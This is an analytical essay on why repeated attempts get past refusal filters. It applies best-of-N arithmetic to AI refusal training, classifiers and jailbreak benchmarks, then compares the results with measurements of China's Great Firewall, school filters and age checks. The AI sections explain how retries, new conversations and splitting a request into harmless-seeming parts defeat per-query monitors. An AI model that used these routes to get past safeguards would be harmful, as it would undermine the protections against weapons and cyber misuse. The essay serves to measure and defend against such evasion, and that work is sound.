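# Why determined users get past AI refusal filters by trying again and again

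## Filters, attempts and the arithmetic of repetition

An AI refusal filter is anything that makes an AI system decline a request. Companies that offer chat models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, use refusal filters to keep those models from helping with weapons, computer break-ins and other serious harms. Most filters judge each request by itself, so a user who is refused can reword the request or simply send it again. No filter catches everything, and a model's answers vary from one run to the next, so users who keep trying tend to succeed. How quickly they succeed can be partly calculated and partly has to be measured. People were getting round web filters long before chat models existed, and that longer record can be compared with the newer one.

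### Refusal training, classifiers and jailbreaks

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline some requests. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe an older form in which the developer teaches the model either to comply fully or to refuse outright. They call this brittle because the model learns to react to the apparent intent of a request and can miss an intent that the user hides. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the training target. Two scoring models now grade each practice answer between 0 and 1, one for safety and one for helpfulness, and the reward is the product of the two grades. A plainly unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is, while a general answer that omits the dangerous detail can score well. This matters for counting attempts because some answers now fall between refusal and success.

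A classifier is a smaller system, separate from the model, that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers usually train one on thousands of examples that staff have labeled safe or unsafe. The classifier infers the boundary from the labels without receiving the written policy behind them, so developers have to retrain it when the policy changes. A newer kind takes the policy as an input along with the text, which makes changes easy but uses more computing power; in some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of all computation. Developers can replace either kind without retraining the main model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company did this in June 2026, training a new classifier to close a gap that Amazon researchers had found.

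Developers generally use both, an approach that the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls defence in depth. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, classifiers and offline detection of abuse as separate layers, although offline detection works after the event and so is not a refusal filter. Layers help because their failure rates multiply. If the model refuses nine in ten harmful requests and the classifier catches nine in ten of the rest, only one in a hundred gets through. That figure is optimistic if wording that fools the model also tends to fool the classifier.

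Such wording is a jailbreak, a way of phrasing or arranging requests that gets past an AI system's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of forbidden requests, and Anthropic ranks it as the most worrying kind. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) put 264 harmful requests to eight models whose weights anyone can download, first plainly and then rewritten with eleven jailbreak techniques. Plain requests drew an unsafe answer 11.08% of the time and rewritten ones 18.65%, but the effect varied widely between models. Three of the five larger models gave *fewer* unsafe answers to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests, possibly because they had learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. A filter's failure rate therefore depends on both the filter and the request.

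A developer could push that rate to zero by refusing everything, but the filter would then produce false positives, which are harmless requests that it blocks. Anthropic came close to this extreme in one field when it launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). By contrast, a classifier system in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* refused only 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of traffic to an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

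A per-query filter decides on a request without using the user's earlier requests. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that standard monitors score a single transcript at a time and so cannot connect one user account with another. The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) evaluate an answer in the context of its whole conversation, which is a real improvement on reading the answer in isolation. But a refused user can open a new conversation, and nothing from the old one carries over. If the user does that every time, the filter is effectively per-query. A stateful defence, as *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) calls it, instead keeps a record of each user's past queries and acts on the accumulated evidence.

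### The cumulative success rate

Let p be the per-attempt success rate, the chance that a single attempt gets past the filter. An attempt then fails with probability 1 − p. If attempts are independent, two in a row both fail with probability (1 − p)², and n in a row all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. In every other case at least one attempt has succeeded. The cumulative success rate is therefore

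1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a filter stops 99 attempts in 100, so that p = 1%, ten attempts give the user a 9.6% chance of at least one success, nearly ten times p. A hundred attempts produce one success on average, but the chance of at least one is 63%, because some users will have more than one success and others none. The chance passes 95% at 299 attempts and 99% at 459. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, do the same calculation for an experiment that drew 392 answers to each request. A request with a 1% chance of success per answer succeeds at least once about 98% of the time.

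If each attempt independently has a small probability p of getting past the filter, a user needs about 3/p attempts for a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3, and for small p the denominator is very close to −p. For a 99% chance, the constant is about 4.6 instead of 3.

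| Per-attempt success rate | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for 95% | Attempts for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

A filter that is ten times better only makes the user try ten times as often. Whether this is a serious obstacle depends on how much time and effort each attempt takes. At one attempt a minute, 2,995 attempts take about fifty hours of typing. But Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, point out that attackers can automate their attempts and send thousands in parallel.

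The same arithmetic limits what a developer can learn from a test in which every attempt fails. Drug-safety specialists use the rule of three, which *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces in the medical literature to 1975. If a side effect never appears among n patients, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is 3/n. The rule also applies to filters. If testers make 300 attempts and all fail, the chance p that a single attempt succeeds could still be as high as 1%, and at that rate a user who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of getting through. To be confident that a user with 100 attempts has no more than a 5% chance, the developer must show that p is below about 0.05%. That takes nearly 6,000 test attempts without a success, almost sixty times as many as the user makes.

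### What has to hold for the formula to be right

The formula rests on four assumptions, and each of them can fail.

- Every attempt has the same p. If some requests are harder than others, the success rate over all of them climbs more slowly than the formula gives for the average p.
- Attempts are independent. If one refusal makes the next more likely, as when a filter always gives the same verdict on the same text, repetition gains less than the formula predicts, and if the user learns from each refusal it gains more.
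- Nothing stops the user. A ban or a limit on the number of requests caps n, and the cumulative success rate stops rising there.
- The user can recognise success. Someone who cannot tell a correct forbidden answer from a wrong one may stop at the wrong one, so the chance of a *useful* success is lower than the formula gives.

Feng and colleagues keep the second assumption, treating every attempt at a given request as a fresh draw with the same chance of success, but they relax the first by letting that chance differ between requests. This change is needed because the refusal rate for a whole test set is an average over many requests. On OpenAI's tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, according to OpenAI, its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If every attempt had the average chance of success, 8.5% against Astra and 41% against Sol, a user would have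 a 95% chance of at least one success within 34 attempts against Astra and within 6 against Sol. But if Astra refused the same 91.5% of requests every time, repeating one of them would gain the user nothing.

The fourth assumption can fail because users may get past a filter and still receive a poor answer. Anthropic found that some jailbreaks make the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science questions, the score fell from 74% to as low as 32%. The loss varied with the jailbreak, and it isn't a reliable protection because Anthropic expects attackers to find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

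Repeated attempts can also lead researchers to overestimate how often a filter fails, because they usually rely on an automated judge to decide which attempts succeeded, and the judge's mistakes accumulate just as successes do. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of refusals as successes, it has a 63% chance of reporting at least one success in 100 attempts against a filter that never fails. Maple and colleagues found that their automated judges tended to mark safe answers as unsafe. Chouldechova and colleagues show that such errors can also distort comparisons. In their worked example, two systems each fail half the time, but a judge that is right in 80% of cases on both reports failure rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other.

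The term "attack success rate" in papers on jailbreaks also causes confusion, because it may mean the share of requests that succeed on one attempt or the share that succeed at least once in many. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and its rival 31%. The first figure came from the best of 392 answers to each request and the second from a single answer, so the comparison cannot show which method is better. Because any rate above zero grows with repetition, a success rate means very little without the number of attempts.

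### Per-attempt success, circumvention and leakage

The cumulative success rate describes one user with one goal. How many people get past a filter and how much gets out are separate quantities, though they are easily confused with it. An invented school with 1,000 pupils and a web filter will illustrate the differences.

The per-attempt success rate, p, is the share of individual attempts that succeed. If pupils make 200 attempts to reach blocked sites and 4 work, p is 2%.

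The circumvention rate is the share of a population that gets round the filter in a given period. If 50 of the 1,000 pupils reach a blocked site during the term, the rate is 5%. The rate depends on how many pupils want to get past the filter at least as much as on how good the filter is. A strong filter in a school with a few hundred bored, patient teenagers may therefore have a higher rate than a weak filter in a school where nobody wants to get past it.

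Total leakage is all the forbidden information that a user, or a group working together, obtains over all their queries. If one of the 50 pupils downloads a blocked archive and shares it, everything in the archive has leaked, even though the other 950 never tried. With an AI system, information can leak even if the filter makes no mistake on any single query and p stays at zero. A user can ask a series of questions, each acceptable alone, and assemble from the answers something the model would have refused to give whole.

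Which quantity matters depends on the harm. A school that wants most pupils to stay off gambling sites can accept a 5% circumvention rate, but even a lower rate is little reassurance to a developer worried about weapons, because one determined user may be enough to cause the harm.

Web filters are a useful comparison because researchers have spent two decades measuring how well they hold up against users who want to get past them, in whole countries as well as in schools and homes. AI classifiers have no comparable history. The most important similarity is that users know at once when a request is blocked and can try another way with little effort. One difference is that a web filter that works from a list of addresses gives the same verdict every time, so users have to find a new route instead of repeating the request. A VPN, or virtual private network, carries traffic through an encrypted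 link and hides its destination from the filter, so one that works unblocks every site at once, much as a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of requests. Studies of web filters also often measure the share of people who get round them, while tests of AI models mostly measure the share of attempts that succeed. Converting one figure into the other requires knowing how many people try and how often.

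## What China's national web filter misses and who gets round it

The Great Firewall is the system the Chinese government uses to filter internet traffic between mainland China and the rest of the world. Computer scientists have tested it by sending forbidden requests across the border and counting how many got through. Parts of the firewall miss a quarter or more of the requests they are supposed to stop, so anyone who tries a few times ought to succeed. Yet other researchers' most recent estimates put the share of people in China who get round the firewall at a few percent.

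### How the firewall inspects traffic

To open a web page, a computer looks up the site's numerical address, connects to it and asks for the page. The firewall can interfere at each step. It can return a false address, drop everything sent to a blocked address, or scan the request for forbidden site names and keywords. To filter keywords, devices along the route inspect passing traffic, and when one finds a forbidden word, it sends both computers a forged message that closes the connection. The device doesn't stop the original request, and *ConceptDoppler* (Crandall, Zinn and colleagues, 2007) found that the page sometimes arrived before the forged message.

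Much of the firewall's filtering happens well inside China's border. When Crandall and colleagues traced it, the first router inside the country did only 29.6% of the filtering, and one request travelled 13 routers into the country before a filter stopped it. A single provider, ChinaNET, did 83.3% of the filtering. Requests to two Chinese cities can therefore be treated quite differently.

No censor can examine all this traffic closely. Censors usually run a quick check on everything and a slower one on whatever looks suspicious, according to *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (Wendzel, Volpert and colleagues, 2025). The survey lists false positives among the main drawbacks of censorship, along with the cost of equipment and staff and damage to the censor's reputation.

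The checks also overlap. Zohaib, Zao and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing and Circumventing SNI-based QUIC Censorship of the Great Firewall of China*, tested about seven million site names against four of the firewall's blocking mechanisms. The four blocklists ranged from about 58,000 to 107,000 names, and 40,447 names appeared on all of them. A user who gets past one check may still be blocked by another, so the miss rate of a single mechanism overstates how often people reach a blocked site.

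### How much gets through

Crandall and colleagues spent two weeks sending requests from outside China to 296 web servers, which they took from the top Google results for six kinds of Chinese web address. The requests contained "FALUN", a word that reliably set off the firewall because it refers to the banned Falun Gong movement. For 84 of the servers, about 28%, the firewall never sent back a forged message.

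The 28% figure is a share of routes, not the chance that any one request would pass. The gaps stayed on the same routes, so repetition would have helped only someone who could try a different server each time and did not mind which one answered. If every request had an independent 28% chance of passing, five requests would give an 81% chance of at least one success.

The same researchers also tested repetition on a single route. For 72 hours in February 2007, they sent requests to one Chinese site, switching between the forbidden word and a harmless one and pausing so that the after-effects of one block were not counted as a second block. At some hours, more than a quarter of the forbidden requests got through. The rate rose and fell with the time of day, so the researchers suspected that heavy traffic was overloading the filter.

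Rambert, Weinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Chinese Wall or Swiss Cheese?*, measured the miss rate per request more systematically. They rented servers inside and outside mainland China and sent requests containing one of 15 keywords that the firewall consistently blocked, varying the keyword's position in the request. They repeated the test daily for five days. When the keyword was in a position that the firewall monitors, the firewall missed 25% of the requests on average. It also reacted to 1% to 3% of requests that should have been harmless.

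This average, too, hides large differences between routes. The firewall filtered requests from a computer in Pittsburgh to servers in Beijing and Guangzhou, but not requests from the same computer to a server in Shanghai. Rambert and colleagues suggest that someone may have switched the filter off on certain routes, by accident or for testing, or that overloaded devices were letting everything through. Their 75% figure covers only unencrypted pages. They found no sign that the firewall decrypts web pages in bulk, although it can read the name of the site at the start of many encrypted connections.

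Some circumvention tools encrypt every byte they send, so the censor can't find a site name or keyword in the traffic. The traffic looks like random data, and the firewall has begun to block some of it for that reason. In *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*, Wu, Sippe and colleagues used nine machines in Beijing to connect to millions of addresses abroad in 2022. They made up to 25 connections to each address and sent the same 50 bytes of random data every time. Of the 5.5 million addresses that gave clear results, 98% were not blocked. At the remaining 109,489, the firewall blocked each connection with a probability of 26.3%. The number of connections that succeeded before a block closely matched what independent draws would produce, so the formula's assumption of independence holds here.

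Even at the addresses it targets, the firewall lets nearly three in four suspect connections through, apparently by design. Wu and colleagues conjecture that this saves computing power and avoids blocking legitimate users. To estimate the risk to legitimate users, they applied the firewall's rules, as far as they could infer them, to 1.7 billion connections on an American university network, where hardly anyone would be evading censorship. The rules would have blocked about 0.6% of them.

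Circumvention traffic is rare, so even an error rate of 0.6% can mean that most blocked connections are harmless. If one connection in a thousand came from a circumvention tool, then out of 100,000 connections the rules would block at most 100 from such tools and about 600 harmless ones. Blocking only a random quarter of the matches reduces the number of harmless connections blocked to about 150, but it reduces the number of circumvention connections blocked in the same proportion. The firewall also improves the ratio between the two by applying these rules only to data centres where customers can rent a server, since people tend to set up circumvention services there.

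Zohaib and colleagues studied how the firewall blocks QUIC, a newer protocol that carried more than 30% of web requests in 2024 by one industry estimate. QUIC encrypts even its opening message, but any observer can work out the key from the message itself. To learn which site a user wants, the firewall has to decrypt the opening message of every connection it checks, which takes a lot of computing power for a whole country. In a week of tests from Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou in November 2024, the firewall blocked the largest share of forbidden connections in the early morning, when few people are online, and the smallest share during the day. When Zohaib and colleagues added traffic of their own, blocking weakened further, which supports the explanation that Crandall's group could only suspect in 2007.

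Because blocking is so erratic, researchers have to use the cumulative formula themselves. A connection to a site on the QUIC blocklist could still succeed, so Zohaib and colleagues tried each site ten times to find out which were listed. They tested between 3 and 6 in the morning, when the firewall blocked at least half of forbidden connections, which gave them a 99.9% chance of seeing at least one block if a site was on the list.

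### What a hit costs the user

At a miss rate of 25%, the cumulative formula gives a user a 76% chance of at least one success in 5 attempts and a 94% chance in 10. But the formula leaves out the penalty that follows a failed request to a foreign server. Rambert and colleagues found that for 90 seconds after blocking a request, the firewall also blocked 50–75% of harmless requests from the same computer to the same server. Crandall and colleagues had observed a 90-second block on one route fourteen years earlier. For QUIC, the firewall blocks everything the user sends to that service on the server for three minutes.

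These penalties only modestly delay someone who wants a single page. If each attempt has a 25% chance of success, a user is blocked three times on average before getting through, and waiting 90 seconds after each block adds four and a half minutes. Ten attempts with a full wait between them take thirteen and a half minutes, which is tedious but would hardly stop anyone who badly wanted the page.

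A filter can miss most of what it inspects and still make a service too unreliable for sustained use. Watching a video or holding a conversation through a circumvention tool takes many successful connections in a row, so repetition helps the censor. If the firewall blocks each suspect connection with a probability of 26.3%, a tool makes fewer than three successful connections on average before the first block. The chance that ten in a row all pass is under 5%, and for twenty it is about 0.2%. After the first block, the firewall stops further connections to that server for several minutes.

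Crandall and colleagues compared the keyword filter to a panopticon, a prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. They argued that a single breach defeats a firewall, but a panopticon is meant to make people censor themselves, and a user would have to evade it almost every time to defeat it. Their measurements are consistent with this idea but don't test it, because they probed routers and did not observe users.

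Because of the penalty, the Great Firewall's response to a harmless request also depends on what the same computer sent a minute before, so it is not strictly a per-query filter. The record is short, though, and in the keyword filter it covers only one computer, one server and one port (the numbered channel on which a service listens), so the user can go to any other server without delay.

### How many people get round it

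Most people who get past the firewall use a VPN or a proxy, a server abroad that fetches blocked pages for them. Few get through by sending the same request over and over. Estimates of the circumvention rate are therefore mostly estimates of how many people use these tools.

Harvard's Berkman Center estimated in 2010 that at most 3% of internet users in countries with substantial filtering used circumvention tools, and that the true share was probably much lower. The estimate covers all those countries together, with no separate rate for China. Zuckerman (2010) explains in *How many people jump the Great Firewall?* that he and his co-authors collected usage figures from the makers of some tools, surveyed VPN companies, and estimated visits to web proxies from advertising data. Their high estimate was just under 19 million users a month, out of 562 million internet users in the filtering countries.

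Some 15 million of the 19 million used simple web proxies, and many of these people did not live under national censorship. The proxies made money from advertising, and their operators preferred American visitors, such as pupils trying to open Facebook on a filtered high-school network. If none of the proxy users had lived in the filtering countries, the rate would have been about 0.7%. The estimate is reliable at most to an order of magnitude, which is how Zuckerman presents it.

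*International Bloggers and Internet Control* (Roberts, Zuckerman and colleagues, 2011) surveyed bloggers who wrote about politics and international affairs, and found a very different rate. Of respondents in heavily filtering countries, 79% used circumvention tools at least occasionally and 43% did so more than once a week. The sample was small, with 244 replies from all countries, and the researchers had chosen people they expected to use such tools. The survey therefore cannot give a national rate, but it is informative about motive, because these bloggers faced the same national filters as everyone else. Among respondents who had never used a tool, excluding those who reported no filtering in their country, 45% said they had no need for blocked content and 32% said they lacked the knowledge or the tools.

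Later estimates of the share of internet users in China who get round the filter vary by a factor of ten. Batke and Edelson, in *Evading the Locknet*, collect figures of about 30% from 2015 and 2018 and about 3% from 2022. They warn that such estimates often rest on small samples or online surveys, or come with no explanation of the method. Some of the fall is probably real, because the government began a crackdown on VPNs in 2017. Lantern, an international circumvention tool, had more than 4 million monthly users in China at the start of 2023 and fewer than half a million by early 2025. But nobody can say how much of the drop from 30% to 3% is due to the crackdown and how much to differences in method.

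Better evidence came from a leak in 2025, when an anonymous source passed on more than 100,000 documents from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that builds surveillance and censorship systems. They included weekly reports on internet traffic in Xinjiang, the north-western region where the government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs. In *Behind the Great Firewall*, Batke and Edelson (2026) used the reports for January to July 2023, which covered two of the region's three big mobile and internet carriers.

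The reports did not count VPN users, so Batke and Edelson estimated a minimum from the traffic to a list of foreign services, most of them blocked:

- On an average day about 154,000 internet addresses connected to the listed services. A person with a working VPN would probably visit several of them, so adding up the services would count the same people more than once.
- The researchers therefore took the service with the most addresses, Google, which had about 48,000 a day.
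- They assumed that the two carriers handled about half of the region's traffic, so they doubled the number and rounded it up to 100,000.
- In a population of 25 million, that is 0.4%.

Batke and Edelson based their upper limit on the volume of traffic. On average, just over 4% of the traffic crossing Xinjiang's borders went to or came from a foreign country. Even if all of it had been VPN traffic to banned sites, VPN traffic could not have exceeded that share. From these two limits, they conclude that VPN users probably made up a low single-digit percentage of the population.

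Both limits are uncertain. The 0.4% may be too high, because many of the 48,000 connections probably failed. The average Google user exchanged only 1.7 megabytes a day, less than a single search requires. The figure may also be too low, because an unapproved VPN would have hidden the user's destination from Geedge, leaving that user out of the count. The 4% is a share of traffic, and VPN users can do most of their browsing without a VPN. If a fifth of the population used VPNs for a twentieth of their traffic, the VPN share of all traffic would be only 1%. The evidence for a low single-digit rate is good, but the upper limit on traffic does not strictly rule out a higher rate.

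Xinjiang is also an unusual place to measure. The authorities there have punished people harshly just for having WhatsApp on their phones. Batke and Edelson expect VPN use to be higher in richer coastal provinces, where software engineers rely on it for work. But they found no sign that Xinjiang had a separate filtering system at the time, so they attribute any regional difference to fear. They think the rate elsewhere could be two or three times as high and still be below 10%.

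In late May and early June 2023, the number of people using WhatsApp rose by several orders of magnitude, mostly on one carrier, which suggests that far more people would have used foreign services if they could. Batke and Edelson do not know what caused the surge. A new circumvention tool may have worked for a short time, or a technical change may have opened a gap in the filter. Even at its peak, WhatsApp was only about 0.1% of all traffic, but the surge came in the region where people had most to fear from being caught.

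### Small obstacles and weak demand

In *Censored* (2018), the political scientist Margaret Roberts offers an explanation for why few people get round China's filter even though it leaks. She argues that Chinese censorship works mainly by friction, making information slower, more expensive or more troublesome to reach, but not unreachable. Most people have only a mild interest in any given piece of political news, so a little extra effort or expense is enough to turn them away. Those with a strong interest persist and get through. The government can tolerate this because friction still keeps the determined few apart from the wider public and avoids the resentment that a total ban would cause. Roberts distinguishes friction from fear of punishment and from flooding, in which the authorities bury unwelcome news under other material.

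Much of Batke and Edelson's *Evading the Locknet* fits this account. China keeps VPNs out of the local app stores, so users have to hear of one from somebody else and install it in an unfamiliar way. Black-market services cost only about $2 to $26 a month, but it is hard to find one that works and replace it when the censors block it. Serious punishment for using one is extremely rare. Domestic apps have also replaced many foreign ones. One user of a circumvention tool tried to move a family chat to Signal, a foreign messaging app, and failed because the rest of the family's life was on the Chinese app WeChat.

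If friction were the main obstacle, removing it should lead people to visit the blocked sites. Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested this in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), a field experiment with university students in Beijing that ran from 2015 to 2017. According to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary by the Stanford research centre SCCEI, they randomly assigned 1,400 students to remain under ordinary censorship or to receive 18 months of free access to a tool for getting round it. For the first part of that time, Chen and Yang also encouraged some of the students with access to read foreign news, including through small payments linked to the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*.

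Students who received only free access to the tool spent virtually no time on foreign news sites. Those who also received encouragement were 14 percentage points, or 25%, more likely to activate it, which implies activation rates of roughly 70% with encouragement and 56% without. So more than half of the students with access alone activated the tool but used it for something other than foreign news. They may have resembled Chinese VPN users at large. In a 2018 industry analysis cited by Batke and Edelson, 54% of VPN users wanted better entertainment.

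Lantern, which summarises research for developers of circumvention tools, reports that after the payments stopped, the encouraged students still spent 3.4 minutes a week more on leading foreign news sites than those with access alone. It also reports that by the end of the experiment, 23% of the newly exposed students were paying $4.50 a month of their own money to keep their access. Yang told the American Economic Association that people had long treated censorship as a matter of information supply and needed to think about demand as well.

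The experiment supports half of the friction argument. It confirms that most people have little initial interest in what the censor hides, which is why small obstacles can be so effective. But friction was not the only thing keeping these students from foreign news, because most of them still did not look when Chen and Yang removed it. WhatsApp usage, by contrast, soared as soon as the obstacle weakened. Friction probably matters most for services that people already want, and a messaging app is obviously useful in a way that a foreign newspaper may not be.

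William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts examined the opposite change, a sudden increase in censorship, in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018). In September 2014, during the protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government blocked Instagram, which had been freely available on the mainland and had many users there. The block led a substantial group of people to get more foreign information than before. Hobbs and Roberts found that millions of people acquired VPNs to keep using Instagram. Many of them then joined Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked for years, and began to read blocked Wikipedia pages on political subjects, although they had shown no particular interest in politics before.

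The block suddenly gave millions of people a reason to get a VPN, because they had lost something they used every day. VPNs were no cheaper or easier to obtain than they had been the day before. Friction can still explain this behaviour if it means the money and effort a VPN takes, weighed against the benefit of having one. It also explains why the effects spread beyond Instagram, since a user has to install a VPN only once and can then use it to reach other blocked sites. A censor who relies on friction therefore has reason to block new services before they become popular, or to make them gradually worse, rather than cut off a large group of habitual users overnight.

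This finding and Chen and Yang's can both be true because the two studies looked at different groups. Chen and Yang gave the same kind of tool to students who mostly had not sought it, and found that on average they ignored the political material it unblocked. Hobbs and Roberts followed people who had made the effort to get a VPN during a political crisis. There were millions of them, so even a small fraction who went on to read about politics would be a large number of people.

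## How well school filters, home filters and age checks hold

Schools, libraries, internet providers and parents run web filters on a much smaller scale than China's, mostly to keep children away from pornography. Since 2023, several governments have also required websites to check visitors' ages. Some researchers test these systems by running a list of pages through a filter and counting its mistakes. Others survey or observe users to learn whether they still reach the material. Users can reach it without defeating the filter by going somewhere it doesn't cover, so a filter can block nine pages in ten and still make little difference to what people see.

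### What the filters block

Przybylski and Nash, in *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (2018), describe two errors a filter can make. Underblocking lets forbidden material through, and overblocking blocks acceptable material (a false positive). They point out that overblocking does the most harm to young people who have nowhere else to look. Gay and transgender adolescents, for example, rely heavily on the internet for information about health and relationships.

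Richardson, Resnick and colleagues measured both errors in *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?* (2002). They imitated teenagers' web searches and ran the results through seven filtering products, six of which were common in schools and libraries.

| Filter setting | Pornography sites blocked | Health sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 87% | 1.4% |
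| Intermediate | 90% | 5% |
| Most restrictive | 91% | 24% |

The strictest filter setting blocked about seventeen times as many health sites as the loosest, but caught only four more pornography sites in every hundred. Even the loosest setting blocked roughly a tenth of the health sites that came up for some searches about sexuality, such as "condoms". The exact rates are out of date because both the products and the web have changed since 2002.

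A filter that misses 9% to 13% of pornography sites is not much of an obstacle to someone who is looking for them, because each new site is another chance to get through. If the misses were independent, a teenager who tried ten different sites would have a 61% chance of finding at least one unblocked at the strictest setting and a 75% chance at the loosest.

### What young people still see

Przybylski and Nash used two surveys to study what children were exposed to online. The earlier one, from 2010, covered children aged 11 to 16 and their parents in 25 countries, nearly all of them European, and yielded 13,176 usable parent-child pairs. Parents said whether they used a filter, and children reported confidentially whether they had seen sexual images online in the past year. In homes without a filter, 23% of children had seen such images, compared with 16% in homes with one.

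Przybylski and Nash used a measure from medicine to judge whether that difference matters in practice: the number of patients a doctor must treat for one more to benefit. The equivalent for filters is 1 divided by the reduction in risk. The reduction was just under 7 percentage points, so 15 households have to use filters to spare one child. For particular kinds of material, the number ranged from 17 for nudity to 77 for violent pornography. Przybylski and Nash had wanted fewer than 10.

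Even 15 is probably too favourable, because parents of younger children were more likely to filter, and younger children see less of this material anyway. At age 11, 29% of parents used a filter and 7.5% of children had seen sexual images; at 16, the figures were 15% and 35%. If filters did nothing and the survey had equal numbers of children at each age, this pattern would still produce a gap of about 3 percentage points between children with and without filters, nearly half the observed gap.

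The second survey covered 1,004 British adolescents aged 14 and 15, each with a caregiver, and the narrow age range removes most of that problem. Przybylski and Nash registered their analysis plan before collecting the data. This time 39% of the adolescents had seen sexual images in the past six months, whether or not the household had a filter. More adolescents had seen violent pornography in filtered homes (14%) than in unfiltered ones (7%).

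It is hard to see how a filter would cause that. Some parents may install one after discovering what their child has been watching, which could also hide a real benefit elsewhere in the data. Przybylski and Nash describe the British result as conclusive evidence that filters were ineffective, which seems too strong for a survey in which parents chose whether to filter. They also call for randomised trials, which could settle the matter.

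Neither survey measured how often children defeat a filter. A child who saw a picture on a friend's phone counted the same as one who got past the filter at home. The answers may also include material that no filter is meant to stop, such as health information or a sex scene in a film.

Figures from schools have the same ambiguity. In *Adolescent Pornography Use and Dating Violence*, 10% of a sample of mostly Black and Hispanic city teenagers said they had viewed pornography in a public high school, in a state that required schools to filter. But some state laws cover only the school's own computers, so a pupil could use a phone without having to bypass a filter. The 10% therefore measures exposure at school, and the share who got past a filter could be much lower.

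### Age checks in the United States

In January 2023, Louisiana became the first state to require pornography sites to verify that visitors are adults. By January 2026, 25 states had such laws in force, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026), and the Supreme Court had upheld the Texas version by six votes to three. Pornhub, the largest site, responded in most of these states by blocking all visitors, including adults. Its two biggest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws and stayed open.

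Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, used Google search data to compare states that passed an age-verification law with a weighted combination of states that had not. Three months after a law passed, searches for the main complying site were down 51%, searches for a large non-complying site were up 48.1%, and searches for VPNs were up 23.6%. This is evidence that some people switched to the non-complying site and that others tried to get around the block. The three percentages have different bases, so adding them doesn't show how many people responded in each way, and people who searched for a VPN may not have used one.

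*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) could separate the two responses because it used browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 American internet users. Software on their devices logged each site they visited and how long they spent there. The software could log visits made through a VPN, because a VPN hides a user's location from websites but doesn't hide browsing from software on the user's own device. The study followed devices from 16 weeks before Pornhub closed in a state to 8 weeks after, and compared them with devices in states where it was still open.

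Time on Pornhub fell by 54%. For the 25 most popular pornography sites together, Brown and colleagues worked out what became of the time that people had spent there before:

| What happened to the time | Out of every 100 hours | Share of time on complying sites |
|---|---|---|
| Was already on sites that ignored the law | 50 | – |
| Continued on complying sites, mostly through VPNs | 30 | 59% |
| Moved to sites that ignored the law | 10 | 21% |
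| Stopped | 10 | 21% |

Unfiltered sites ended up with 60 of the 100 hours, twice as many as VPNs carried. But most of those 60 hours came from people who were already using such sites. People who lost normal access to their usual site spent about three times as many hours on it by getting round the block as they spent on rival sites.

Brown and colleagues inferred VPN use from the time people still spent on sites that should have been closed or restricted, which would include time from any visitors who passed an age check legally. The data also miss private browsing, and 87% of the devices were desktop computers, although most people watch pornography on phones.

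A larger limitation is that the panel included only adults, while the laws are meant for minors. The indirect evidence about minors is mixed. Users aged 18 to 24 cut back less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs, but use fell more on desktop computers in homes with children than on those in homes without.

VPNs work well here because most sites apply the check only to visitors who appear to be in a place that requires it. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) describes a test of 154 adult websites through two commercial VPN services. One site appeared to detect and block the VPNs, and two more demanded verification from visitors everywhere. So for about 98% of the sites, the strength of the age check hardly matters to someone with a VPN. The test did not measure how many people use a VPN to avoid the checks.

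### VPNs and substitutes in Britain

Since 25 July 2025, Britain's rules have required pornography sites, and other services with material harmful to children, to use what the law calls highly effective age checks. Users completed more than 69 million checks on 32 services between July and December that year, according to the *Report on the use of age assurance*, which the communications regulator Ofcom published in July 2026.

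The number of people using VPN apps each day temporarily doubled to about 1.5 million, a figure that the UK government's *Children’s circumvention behaviours online* repeats. Ofcom's *Monitoring of VPN usage under the Online Safety Act* explains that the figure is based on data from Apptopia, a commercial firm, so it deserves some caution. It also covers people of all ages and every reason for using a VPN. The timing makes it likely that many wanted to avoid age checks, but the figure doesn't show how many succeeded or how many were children.

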